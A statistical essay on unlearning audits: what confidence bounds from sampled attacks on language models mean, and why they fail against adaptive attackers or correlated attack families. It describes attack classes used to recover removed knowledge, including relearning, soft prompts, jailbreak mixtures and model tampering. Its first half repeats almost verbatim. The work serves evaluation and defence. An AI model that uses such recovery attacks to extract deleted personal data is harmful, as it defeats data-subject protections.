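# Why confidence bounds from sampled attacks do not cover adaptive attackers in unlearning audits

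## What an unlearning audit samples and what its confidence bound says

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses particular data or facts but keeps the rest of its abilities. The data to remove form the forget set, and the data the model should keep form the retain set. Ideally, the changed model would behave exactly like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Testers can rarely make this comparison for large language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes such retraining as computationally infeasible for modern models, so testers have to rely on indirect evidence. For example, they can attack the model to try to recover the knowledge, and if they try hard and fail, the knowledge may be gone.

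Part of the demand for evidence is legal. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their data deleted, and Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that a provider who receives such a request must show the user that the deletion happened. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) set a related standard that, for a model to be called anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of getting the data through queries, should be insignificant, given "all the means reasonably likely to be used". The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025), reads this as a condition that must hold for each person whose data went into the model. On that reading, a single public figure whose data are easier to extract could invalidate the claim that the model is anonymous.

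Calling something "insignificant" seems to require a number. An auditor can produce one by trying some attacks, counting how many work, and reporting an upper confidence bound on the success rate. Whether that bound is relevant to a determined attacker depends on what the auditor sampled.

(There are other sorts of evidence. Tiwary and colleagues have the provider, who holds both the original model and the unlearned one, compare how likely each finds the forget-set text. But they also show that a provider can train this gap into a model on purpose, and the gap doesn't tell an outsider whether some attack still gets the text out.)

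### Attacks and recoveries

Here, an attack is any procedure for recovering the removed knowledge. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, sorts its tests into four classes. Model-side attacks modify or retrain the model's parameters. Input-side attacks change the query but not the parameters. Representation-side audits read the model's internal activations with a separate probe. Score-side attacks use the likelihoods the model assigns to text to infer whether an item was in the training data.

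For model-side and input-side attacks, the same work measures recovery as the model's score on forget-set questions under attack minus its score without the attack. A model that answers 5% of those questions correctly normally and 30% after some retraining would show a recovery of 25 percentage points. An audit that counts successes needs a cruder, yes-or-no criterion for whether each attempt recovered the knowledge.

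The choice of criterion can substantially change the count. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that multiple-choice tests often overstate the success of unlearning compared with open questions. Tests can also understate it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that an attack that retrains the model may itself add the information that the tester then "recovers". From here on, a recovery is an attempt that succeeds by the audit's stated criterion, even if that criterion is flawed.

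Some notation makes the rest easier. Let D be the attack distribution, the probability distribution from which the auditor draws attacks. Let S be the success set, which contains every attack that would recover the knowledge from the particular model under audit. (Many models pick their words partly at random. To keep things tidy, count the random seed as part of the attack, so that every attack either definitely succeeds or definitely fails.) The average recovery rate is then

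p = D(S),

the probability that one draw from D lands in S. The auditor makes n attempts. Note that S depends on the model, D depends on the auditor, and p depends on both.

### What a bound of 1% means

Take an audit with n = 300 attempts and no recoveries. If the attempts are independent draws from D (often a doubtful assumption, and one that needs its own treatment), then the chance of a clean sheet is (1 − p)^300. The larger p is, the smaller that chance. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, reports the value of p at which the chance of so few recoveries has fallen to 5%. With no recoveries that means solving (1 − U)^300 = 0.05, which gives

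U = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. If the auditor had seen k recoveries instead of none, U would be the value at which a binomial count with n trials and success probability U comes out at k or lower exactly 5% of the time.

Whatever the true value of p, an auditor who draws n attacks independently from D and computes U in this way has at least a 95% chance of getting a U no smaller than p. That probability describes how often the method would succeed if many auditors each drew a fresh set of attacks from D and ran them on the same model. With 300 attacks each and a p of 2%, about 0.2% of the auditors would see no recoveries and wrongly report a bound of 1%. If p were 0.5%, about 22% would see no recoveries and report 1%, which would be a correct bound even though the model leaks.

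After the audit, U is fixed at 0.99% and p is a fixed but unknown rate, so the bound either covers p or doesn't. People often restate the result as "there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%", but that is a different claim and requires a prior distribution over p.

Both percentages in the guarantee are probabilities under D, and neither takes into account how an attacker chooses an attack. The 95% applies to repeated sets of 300 draws, and the 1% applies to one further draw. The audit therefore bounds the chance of success for someone who attacks by drawing once from D. Someone who deliberately chooses an attack will recover the knowledge if that attack is in S and fail if it isn't, regardless of the weight D gave it. Applying the bound to anyone who doesn't draw from D requires an additional argument connecting their choices to D.

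Papers differ in how they divide the 5% error allowance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) states the two-sided version, which puts half the error on each side and would give a bound of 1.2% for the same sample with no successful attacks. An auditor who reports only an upper bound may put the whole 5% on that side, as the 1% figure does.

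### Three hundred outputs, three hundred prompts, three hundred procedures

The arithmetic is the same whatever the 300 attempts consist of, but the meaning of the result is not.

Suppose first that the auditor asks one question 300 times and collects 300 answers. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, built their binary leakage bound for this situation. Most evaluations had used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its likeliest next token and so gives one fixed answer per question. Deployed models usually sample their tokens instead, and information that never shows up in the likeliest answer may show up in others. So Scholten and colleagues fix a prompt, sample n answers, count the k that leak, and compute

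M_bin = B(1 − α; k + 1, n − k),

where B is the quantile function of the beta distribution and α is the permitted error rate. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound in another notation (put in k = 0, n = 300 and α = 0.05, and it gives the same 0.99%). Their Proposition 1 is that, with probability at least 1 − α, M_bin is an upper bound on the probability that the next sample leaks.

One audit tested a version of the Llama 2 language model that earlier researchers had altered to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The test set pairs questions with keywords, and an answer counts as a leak if it contains the keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared not to leak. Under sampling, the bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

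An upper bound can be high merely because the sample is small, so it is worth checking that this isn't what happened. At the paper's default settings, 1,024 answers per question and 99% confidence, a question with no leaks at all would get a bound of about 0.45%. To push the bound past 10% takes roughly 80 leaking answers. The 38% figure therefore reflects leaks that the sampling turned up, and the greedy test had missed them. (Each bound carries its own 1% risk of error, though. Anyone who wants a hundred such bounds to hold together has to divide the 1% among them.)

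Here, p is the probability that the model's next answer to this exact question leaks under these decoding settings. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot assess a model's outputs for every possible input, and they analyse fixed inputs instead. A reworded question has a new output distribution with a new p, and the 1,024 answers give no guarantee about that new p.

Decoding settings also affect which leaks an audit can find. The experiments used top-p sampling at 0.9, which at each step keeps the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability and discards the rest. A leak that has to begin with a discarded token has zero probability in the audit, but a positive probability for a user who can turn the filter off. Raising the temperature also makes unlikely tokens more common. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues that involves harmful answers instead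 of unlearned facts, sampling the same model with the same prompt found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

p is the leak rate per answer. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises earlier probabilistic evaluation for averaging leakage over single generations, even though a user can ask again. If each answer leaks with probability 1% and the answers are independent, asking 100 times produces at least one leak 63% of the time.

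Nazeri and colleagues also show that finding nothing harmful in a sample is little evidence that S is empty. A language model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch has a probability. Their algorithm explores the promising parts of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Since unexplored branches can only add to the total, the sum is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. In one experiment on a small Llama model, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found nothing harmful, and the Clopper-Pearson upper bounds ranged from about 4% to 5%. With the same budget, the tree search proved a lower bound above zero at every setting they tried, though always below one in a million. Both results are correct. The sampled audit had almost no chance of finding answers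 that rare, so its failure to find any did not show that none existed.

Now suppose the auditor writes a prompt generator and draws 300 different prompts from it. The 1% then bounds the average over that generator. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for audits of this kind. The user writes a program that assembles random prompts from parts, and a function in the program assigns each part a weight. The normalised weights are the probabilities, so anyone can read D in the code. To keep the draws independent and identically distributed, *Lumos* requires every run to start from the same state and any outside tool, such as a second model that judges the answers, to carry nothing over between runs.

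One of the paper's tests concerns private email addresses. The models it tests had not been through unlearning, but the inference is the same. The test uses ten specifications, each of which joins a prompt based on the Enron email corpus to a random mixture of jailbreak instructions, with 50 prompts drawn for each. For every prompt, the verification tool Beaver computed bounds on the probability that the model's answer would not reveal private data, taken over all the answers the model could give. At 95% confidence, the bounds for Qwen-3 (4B) averaged 0.52 to 0.76, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing the information. When a single answer was sampled per prompt with the model's default decoding, the interval for not leaking was 0.94 to 0.99, or a leak rate between 1% and 6%.

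For the same model under the same sort of adversarial prompts, one method puts leakage at 24% or more and the other at 6% or less. These results are consistent because, as Chaudhary and colleagues explain, the sampled figure covers only the default decoding scheme, whereas the Beaver figure covers all possible generations. But somebody who saw just one figure, labelled "privacy leakage, 95% confidence", would have no way to guess the other.

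A leak rate measured over a prompt distribution is also an average over people. Suppose the prompts ask about 200 individuals equally often, and the model always reveals one person's data but never anyone else's. Then p is 0.5%. As computed above, an audit of 300 draws finds no leaks about 22% of the time, and an auditor who then reports an upper bound of 1% is correct. But Clyde & Co reads the regulators' opinion as setting a standard for each data subject, and this model fails that standard.

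Finally, the auditor might sample whole attack procedures. Each sample would be a complete run, such as a retraining run with its own data and learning rate, or an automated prompt search from its random starting point to its last step. Chaudhary and colleagues come close to this with a specification in which the next question in a conversation depends on whether the model complied with the previous one. Each sample is an entire conversation, and the bound covers conversations that follow that one rule.

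At this level, a result of 0 out of 300 would be a claim about attack procedures, which sounds much closer to what a regulator wants to know. Sampling is also hardest to make sense of here. The model itself supplies the distribution of answers to a fixed prompt, and a programmer can write down a distribution of prompts, but nobody has a distribution over attack procedures, which would have to include those not yet invented.

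### Where D comes from

In practice, auditors mostly take the simpler approach of collecting attacks that others have published. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes of the hidden layers, the logit lens (which reads a model's intermediate computation as if it were output), optimised "soft" prompts made of numbers instead of words, and relearning, which briefly retrains the model on related text or places such text in the prompt. An auditor picks some of these attacks and runs some number of variants of each.

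The auditor did not draw the 300 attacks on that list at random from a larger set. Once the auditor has run them all, the recovery rate on the list is known to be exactly zero, so there is nothing left to estimate with a confidence bound. (A little randomness remains if the model samples its answers.) The 1% figure makes sense only if the 300 attacks can be treated as a random draw from a larger population of attacks. That is an assumption about how the auditor chose them, and the auditor can't test it using the results of the attacks.

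The attack success rate, the standard summary for unlearning in image generators, has the same structure. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define it as the fraction of prompts in a finite, curated set that still produce the forbidden concept. D therefore puts equal weight on every prompt in the set and no weight on anything else. They point out that a low rate can only show that one particular search failed to find an attack.

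To fix this, they specify a distribution over small shifts of the concept's numerical representation inside the model, and bound the probability of failure under that distribution. This is an improvement because the samples are now actually drawn from the distribution the bound refers to.

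## What an unlearning audit samples and what its confidence bound says

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses particular data or facts but keeps its other abilities. The data to remove form the forget set, and everything the model should keep forms the retain set. Ideally, the changed model would behave exactly like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Testers can rarely make that comparison for large language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes such retraining as computationally infeasible for modern models, so testers rely on indirect evidence, such as the results of attacks on the model. If a tester tries hard to recover the knowledge and fails, the knowledge may be gone.

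Part of the demand for evidence is legal. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to demand the deletion of their data. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh argue in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (2026) that a provider who receives such a request must show the user that the data were deleted. Under a related standard from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), a model can be called anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant given "all the means reasonably likely to be used". The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025), reads this as a condition that must hold for each person whose data went into the model. On that reading, a single public figure whose data are easier to extract could prevent the whole model from being called anonymous.

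The word "insignificant" seems to require a number. An auditor can supply one by trying some attacks, counting how many work, and reporting an upper confidence bound on their success rate. Whether that bound applies to a determined attacker depends on which attacks the auditor sampled.

(There are other sorts of evidence. Tiwary and colleagues have the provider, who holds both the original model and the unlearned one, compare how likely each finds the forget-set text. But they also show that a provider can train this gap into a model on purpose, and the gap doesn't tell an outsider whether some attack still gets the text out.)

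### Attacks and recoveries

An attack here is any procedure for recovering the removed knowledge. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, sorts its tests into four classes. Model-side attacks modify or retrain the model's parameters. Input-side attacks change only the query. Representation-side audits read the model's internal activations with a separate probe. Score-side attacks use the likelihoods the model assigns to text to infer whether an item was in the training data.

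For attacks on the model's behaviour, the same work measures recovery as the model's score on questions from the forget set under attack minus its score without the attack. A model that answers 5% of those questions correctly before the attack and 30% after some retraining would show a recovery of 25 points. An audit that counts successes needs a cruder, yes-or-no criterion for whether each attempt recovered the knowledge.

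The choice of criterion can considerably change the count that the statistics start from. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that multiple-choice tests often overstate the success of unlearning, compared with open questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the possibility of the opposite error, in which an attack itself adds the information that the tester then "recovers". From here on, a recovery is an attempt that succeeds by the audit's stated criterion, even if that criterion is flawed.

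Some notation makes the rest easier. Let D be the attack distribution, the probability distribution from which the auditor draws attacks. Let S be the success set, which contains every attack that would recover the knowledge from the particular model under audit. (Many models pick their words partly at random. To keep things tidy, count the random seed as part of the attack, so that every attack either definitely succeeds or definitely fails.) The average recovery rate is then

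p = D(S),

the probability that one draw from D lands in S. The auditor makes n attempts. Note that S depends on the model, D depends on the auditor, and p depends on both.

### What a bound of 1% means

Take an audit with n = 300 attempts and no recoveries. If the attempts are independent draws from D (often a doubtful assumption, and one that needs its own treatment), then the chance of a clean sheet is (1 − p)^300. The larger p is, the smaller that chance. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, reports the value of p at which the chance of so few recoveries has fallen to 5%. With no recoveries that means solving (1 − U)^300 = 0.05, which gives

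U = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. If the auditor had seen k recoveries instead of none, U would be the value at which a binomial count with n trials and success probability U comes out at k or lower exactly 5% of the time.

Whatever the true value of p, an auditor who draws n attacks independently from D and computes U in this way has at least a 95% probability of getting a U no smaller than p. This probability is over the random draw of attacks. Suppose many auditors each draw a fresh set of 300 attacks from D and run them on the same model. If p is 2%, about 0.2% of the auditors see no recoveries and wrongly report a bound of 1%. If p is 0.5%, about 22% see no recoveries and report the same bound, which is correct even though the model does leak.

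After the audit, U is fixed at 0.99% and p is fixed but unknown, so the bound either covers p or doesn't. People often restate the result as "there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%", which is a different claim and needs a prior distribution over p.

Both percentages in the guarantee describe draws from D, not an attacker's choices. The 95% refers to repeated sets of 300 draws, and the 1% refers to one further draw. Someone who chooses an attack for their own reasons will recover the knowledge if that attack is in S and fail if it isn't, regardless of the weight D gave it. The audit does bound the chances of a person who attacks by drawing once from D. Applying the bound to anyone else requires an additional argument that connects their choices to D.

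Papers allocate the 5% error probability differently, which matters when comparing their published figures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which puts half the error on each side and would give a bound of 1.2% for the same sample with no successful attacks. An auditor who reports only an upper bound may put the whole 5% on that side, which is how the 1% figure was calculated.

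### Outputs, prompts and procedures

The arithmetic is the same whatever the 300 attempts consist of, but the meaning of the result is not.

Suppose that the auditor asks one question 300 times and collects 300 answers. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, built their binary leakage bound for this situation. Most evaluations had used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its likeliest next token and so gives one fixed answer per question. Deployed models usually sample their tokens instead, and information that never shows up in the greedy answer may show up in others. So Scholten and colleagues fix a prompt, sample n answers, count the k that leak, and compute

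M_bin = B(1 − α; k + 1, n − k),

where B is the quantile function of the beta distribution and α is the permitted error rate. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound in another notation (put in k = 0, n = 300 and α = 0.05, and it gives the same 0.99%). Their Proposition 1 is that, with probability at least 1 − α, M_bin is an upper bound on the probability that the next sample leaks.

The test used a version of Llama 2 that earlier researchers had altered to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. Each question has a keyword, and an answer counts as a leak if it contains that keyword. The model appeared not to leak under greedy decoding, but under sampling, the bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

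An upper bound can be high merely because the sample is small, so it is worth checking that this isn't what happened. At the paper's default settings, 1,024 answers per question and 99% confidence, a question with no leaks at all would get a bound of about 0.45%. To push the bound past 10% takes roughly 80 leaking answers. The 38% figure therefore reflects leaks that the sampling turned up and the greedy test had missed. (Each bound carries its own 1% risk of error, though. Anyone who wants a hundred such bounds to hold together has to divide the 1% among them.)

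Here, p is the probability that the next answer to this exact question leaks under these decoding settings. Scholten and colleagues write that their framework cannot assess a model's outputs for every possible input and that they analyse fixed inputs instead. Rewording the question gives a new output distribution with a new p, and the 1,024 answers provide no guarantee about it.

The decoding settings also affect what an audit can find. The experiments used top-p sampling at 0.9, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to make up 90% of the probability. A leak that has to begin with a discarded token has zero probability in the audit but a positive probability for a user who can turn the filter off. Nazeri and colleagues tested for harmful answers rather than unlearned facts. With the same prompt and model, sampling found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and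 four at 1.0, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

The leak rate p is per answer. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises earlier probabilistic evaluation for averaging leakage over single generations, even though a user can ask again. If each answer leaks with probability 1% and the answers are independent, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one leak.

Nazeri and colleagues also show that finding no harmful answers in a sample is weak evidence that S is empty. A language model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which every branch has a probability. Their algorithm explores the promising parts of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Since unexplored branches can only add to the total, the sum is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.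 In one experiment on a small Llama model, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found nothing harmful, and the Clopper-Pearson upper bounds ran from about 4% to 5%. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower bound above zero at every setting they tried, though never as high as one in a million. Both results are correct. Sampling with that budget had almost no chance of finding answers that rare, but it would have been wrong to conclude that they did not exist.

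Suppose the auditor writes a generator of prompts and draws 300 different prompts from it. The 1% then bounds the average over that generator. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for audits of this kind. The user writes a program that assembles random prompts from parts, with a function that assigns each part a weight. The normalised weights are the probabilities, so anyone can read D in the code. To keep the draws independent and identically distributed, Chaudhary and colleagues require every run to start from the same state and any outside tool, such as a second model that judges the answers, to carry nothing over between runs.

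One of the paper's tests concerns private email addresses. The models had not been through unlearning, but the inference is the same. The researchers wrote ten specifications, each combining a prompt based on the Enron email corpus with a random mixture of jailbreak instructions, and drew 50 prompts for each. For every prompt, a verification tool called Beaver computed bounds on the probability, over all the answers the model could give, that the answer would not reveal private data. At 95% confidence, the bounds for Qwen-3 (4B) averaged 0.52 to 0.76, so the paper's headline is that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing the information. When the researchers instead sampled one answer per prompt with the model's default decoding, the interval for not leaking was 0.94 to 0.99, which is a leak rate between 1% and 6%.

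The same model, under the same sort of adversarial prompts, therefore leaks at least 24% of the time by one method and at most 6% by the other. These figures don't contradict each other because, as Chaudhary and colleagues explain, the sampled figure covers only the default decoding scheme, whereas the Beaver figure covers all possible generations. But a reader who saw only one of them, labelled "privacy leakage, 95% confidence", could not infer the other.

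A prompt distribution also averages over people. Suppose the prompts cover 200 individuals equally often, and the model always reveals one person's data and never anyone else's. Then p is 0.5%. An audit of 300 draws would find no leaks about 22% of the time, and an auditor who then reported an upper bound of 1% would be correct. The model would still fail the European standard as Clyde & Co reads it, because the standard must be met for each data subject.

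The auditor might instead draw whole attack procedures. Each attempt would be a complete run, such as a retraining run with its own data and learning rate, or an automated prompt search from its random starting point to its last step. Chaudhary and colleagues come close to this with a specification in which the next question in a conversation depends on whether the model complied with the previous one. Each draw is an entire conversation, and the bound covers only conversations that follow that rule.

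If an audit sampled attack procedures, a result of 0 out of 300 would be a claim about procedures, which seems much closer to what a regulator wants to know. But this kind of sampling is also the hardest to make sense of, because nobody has a distribution over all attack procedures, which would have to include ones not yet invented. By contrast, the model supplies the distribution of answers to a fixed prompt, and a programmer can write down a distribution of prompts.

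### Where D comes from

The easy option for an auditor is to use published attacks. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes of the hidden layers, the logit lens (which reads a model's intermediate computation as if it were output), soft prompts (optimised prompts made of numbers instead of words), and relearning (briefly retraining the model on related text, or putting such text in the prompt). The auditor chooses some of these attacks and a number of variants of each, then runs them all.

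The auditor did not sample that list from a larger population. If the auditor runs all 300 attacks on it and none works, the recovery rate on the list is exactly zero, and a confidence bound has nothing to estimate. A little randomness remains if the model samples its answers. The 1% figure makes sense only if the 300 attacks can be treated as a random draw from a larger population of attacks. That is an assumption about how the auditor chose them, and the results of the attacks can't test it.

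The attack success rate, the standard summary for image generators, has the same structure. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) defines it as the fraction of a finite set of adversarial prompts that still produce the forbidden concept. In the notation used here, D is the uniform distribution over these prompts. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante point out that a low rate can show only that one particular search failed to find an attack.

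Mansi and colleagues address this by specifying a distribution over small shifts of the concept's numerical representation inside the model and bounding the probability of failure under that distribution. This is an improvement because an auditor can then draw actual samples. However, they claim more than the mathematics supports when they write that the bound holds "uniformly" over the neighbourhood of the concept. The quantity they define is the probability of failure for a random draw from the chosen distribution, and a different distribution over the same neighbourhood would give a different probability.

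Even when the model and S stay the same, p can depend heavily on the weights. For example, a suite might consist of 240 paraphrased questions, 50 jailbreak prompts and 10 relearning runs, used on a model where paraphrases and jailbreaks never work and relearning works one time in five. All ten relearning runs would fail with probability 0.8^10, about 11%, so the audit could plausibly record no successes. If every attempt counts equally, p is 20% × 10/300, or 0.67%, and the reported bound of 1% is correct. If each attack family (a group of attacks that share a method) gets a third of the weight, p is 6.7%. For an attacker who uses only relearning, the success rate is 20%, and the ten relearning runs on their own support a bound no lower than 26%.

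An auditor can try to justify one set of weights over another, for instance by what attackers have used in the past or by the resources each attack requires. The EDPB refers to means "reasonably likely to be used", which suggests this approach but gives no frequencies. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that the field lacks a unified evaluation standard, so auditors have no convention to follow either. Two competent auditors may therefore weight the same attacks differently and report different values of p for one model. More attempts won't settle which of them is right, because the attempts are evidence about S, not about the weights, which are part of D.

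## When the attack attempts are not independent

The 1% bound comes from (1 − p)^300, which multiplies the failure probabilities of 300 attempts. This is valid only if each attempt is an independent draw from D and nobody has adjusted the model in response to the sampled attacks. Real audits often violate one or both conditions, and the reported bound is then usually too low.

### Attacks that fail together

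Suppose the 300 attempts come from 10 attack families, such as paraphrases, translations and relearning runs, with 30 attempts in each. If one paraphrase fails, the next will probably fail too, because whatever stops the first tends to stop the second. Thirty failed paraphrases are therefore weaker evidence than 30 independent failures.

The intraclass correlation, r, measures how much weaker. Here it is the correlation between the results of two attempts from the same family. Imagine that every family has its own success rate, and that the auditor draws families at random from a larger population of them. Then p is the average of the family success rates, and

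r = Var(family success rate) / (p(1 − p)).

If all families have the same success rate, r = 0 and the grouping makes no difference. If each family either always works or never works, r = 1, and the other 29 attempts from a family add no information after the first.

The usual correction is the design effect, which the statistician Kish introduced for surveys and which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation. For families of m attempts each, it is

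1 + (m − 1)r.

The design effect is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the measured success rate. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would provide as much information. With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5 and the effective sample size is 300/15.5, or about 19. Using this effective sample size in the formula for an audit with no successful attacks gives a bound of about 14%.

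| r | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

More attempts from the same ten families barely help. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of families divided by r, so with r = 0.5, even a million attempts from ten families count as at most 20 independent attempts. Spreading the original 300 attempts over 100 families of three would give an effective sample size of 150 and a bound of 2%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same limit for repeated answers to one question. In its worked example, taking six answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by five ninths, and taking more can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

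The 14% is approximate because the design effect corrects a variance, whereas the bound after zero recoveries depends on the probability of seeing none. That probability can differ between two populations of families with the same r. With r = 0.5 and 10 families of 30, the exact bound is about 15% if most families never work and the rest work a little over half the time. If the family success rates instead follow a beta distribution, a smooth spread between 0 and 1, the exact bound is about 7%, which is still well above 1%.

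Whether the auditor needs this correction depends on the claim. If D consists of exactly these ten families with equal weight, and the 30 attempts within each are independent draws, then the original 1% bound is valid for the average over the ten, however much their success rates differ. (The chance of no attempt succeeding is the product of (1 − p_f)^30 over the families, where p_f is a family's success rate. That product is never larger than (1 − p)^300, where p is the average success rate.) *GYROval* cites a similar result by Abadie and colleagues, that whether to adjust for clusters depends on how the analyst sampled, not on correlation alone. The same data can therefore support both "at most 1% on average over these ten families" and "at most 14% on average over the population these ten came from". Only the 14% claim has any bearing on an eleventh family, and it requires the ten to be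 a random draw from a population that includes the eleventh.

### Where a value of r could come from

An audit with no recoveries can't estimate r from its own results. Every family has an observed success rate of zero, so there is no variation between families to measure. If p is close to zero, 300 failures are about as likely with r = 0 as with r = 1.

Standard software will nevertheless return an answer, and it is a bad one. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for evaluations whose questions come in related groups:

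SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ),

where s_{i,c} is the score on question i in cluster c, s̄ is the average score and SE is the ordinary standard error. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the extra sum is about zero. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. But when all the scores are zero, every term in the formula is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%.

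Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using intervals based on the central limit theorem (the usual "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors") for small evaluations. They simulated evaluations with known success rates and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained it 92.5% of the time. With small numbers of clustered questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage. Clopper-Pearson intervals also failed because they assume independence. Of the methods they tested, only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate worked for clustered questions.

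An auditor could use that model, but it needs a prior for how much the clusters differ, and if no attack succeeds, the data do little to revise that prior. In the notation used here, the default prior of Bowyer and colleagues puts half its weight on values of r above 0.59, which may or may not be sensible for attack families. More families would help, but *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for cluster-robust methods, and few audits have 50 distinct kinds of attack.

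So r has to come from elsewhere, such as past audits in which some attacks worked. Miller's figures for ordinary benchmarks give a rough idea of what is normal. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, so it resembles an audit that translates its prompts. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones, and r is about 0.28. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05 and r is roughly 0.5, assuming every passage has the same number of questions. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10 and r is about 0.1. These items are not attacks, but they suggest that values of r from 0.1 to 0.5 are not unusual when test items share material. Over that range, the bound in the table above rises from about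 4% to 14%.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, come closest to measuring the extent to which different attacks succeed on the same unlearned models. They ran 11 attacks on each of 65 versions of one Llama 3 model, from which eight unlearning methods had removed hazardous biology knowledge. They recorded how much each attack raised each version's score on biology questions, then grouped the attacks by how closely these gains correlated across the versions.

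Attacks with similar algorithms were mostly grouped together, which supports counting by family. But the attacks that retrained the model on biology papers differed considerably from one another, so an auditor who labeled them all "relearning" would have put quite different tests in one family. Pruning (deleting some of the model's weights) and retraining on harmless text behaved like gradient-free prompt attacks, even though prompt attacks don't change the weights. The 11 attacks amount to fewer than 11 distinct tests, since three components account for 89% of the variation in success.

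These results don't give a value for r, however, because Che and colleagues measured whether two attacks do well on the same models, whereas r describes differences between families on a single model. Their 65 models were also far from independent. 64 of them came in sets of eight checkpoints, each set from a single training run, so Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

Attempts can also succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the attack method. In one experiment, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* attacked an original model and two unlearned versions of it, made with RMU and NPO, using three task formats. Both methods reduced the attack's success rate only slightly in one format and significantly in another. In the third, where the model had to generate an answer, RMU reduced the success rate but NPO raised it above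 the original model's. If all 300 attempts use one format, the audit has a sample size of one for formats, regardless of how many attack families it includes.

### When each attempt depends on the last

Human red-teamers, and many automated ones, try an attack, read the response and adjust the next attempt, rather than drawing attacks from a list. Their attempts are dependent and have no common success rate p, so the binomial calculation doesn't apply. A different argument does give a bound, but on a different quantity.

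Let p_t be the probability that attempt t succeeds, given everything that happened before it. Keep a running score that starts at 1. After each failure, divide it by (1 − p_t), and at the first success, set it to 0. Before each attempt, the expected value of the next score equals the current score, which makes the sequence a martingale. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and has this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After 300 failures the score is

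1 / [(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_300)].

A tester who sees 300 failures can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the product in the denominator is above 0.05. The average of p_1 to p_300 must then be below 0.99%, the same figure as for independent draws.

This 0.99% bound applies to the average chance of success over the attempts the tester made, along the path the tester happened to take. It barely constrains the chance that the next attempt succeeds. If every p_t were zero except the last, and the last were 90%, the average would be only 0.3%. This could happen if the tester worked out how to break the model just before the last attempt and then ran out of budget. If the tester chooses attacks without any randomness, and the model's random seed counts as part of the attack, then each p_t is either 0 or 1. After 300 failures they were all 0, so it is true but useless to say that their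 average is below 1%. The average also excludes any attack that the tester had no chance of trying.

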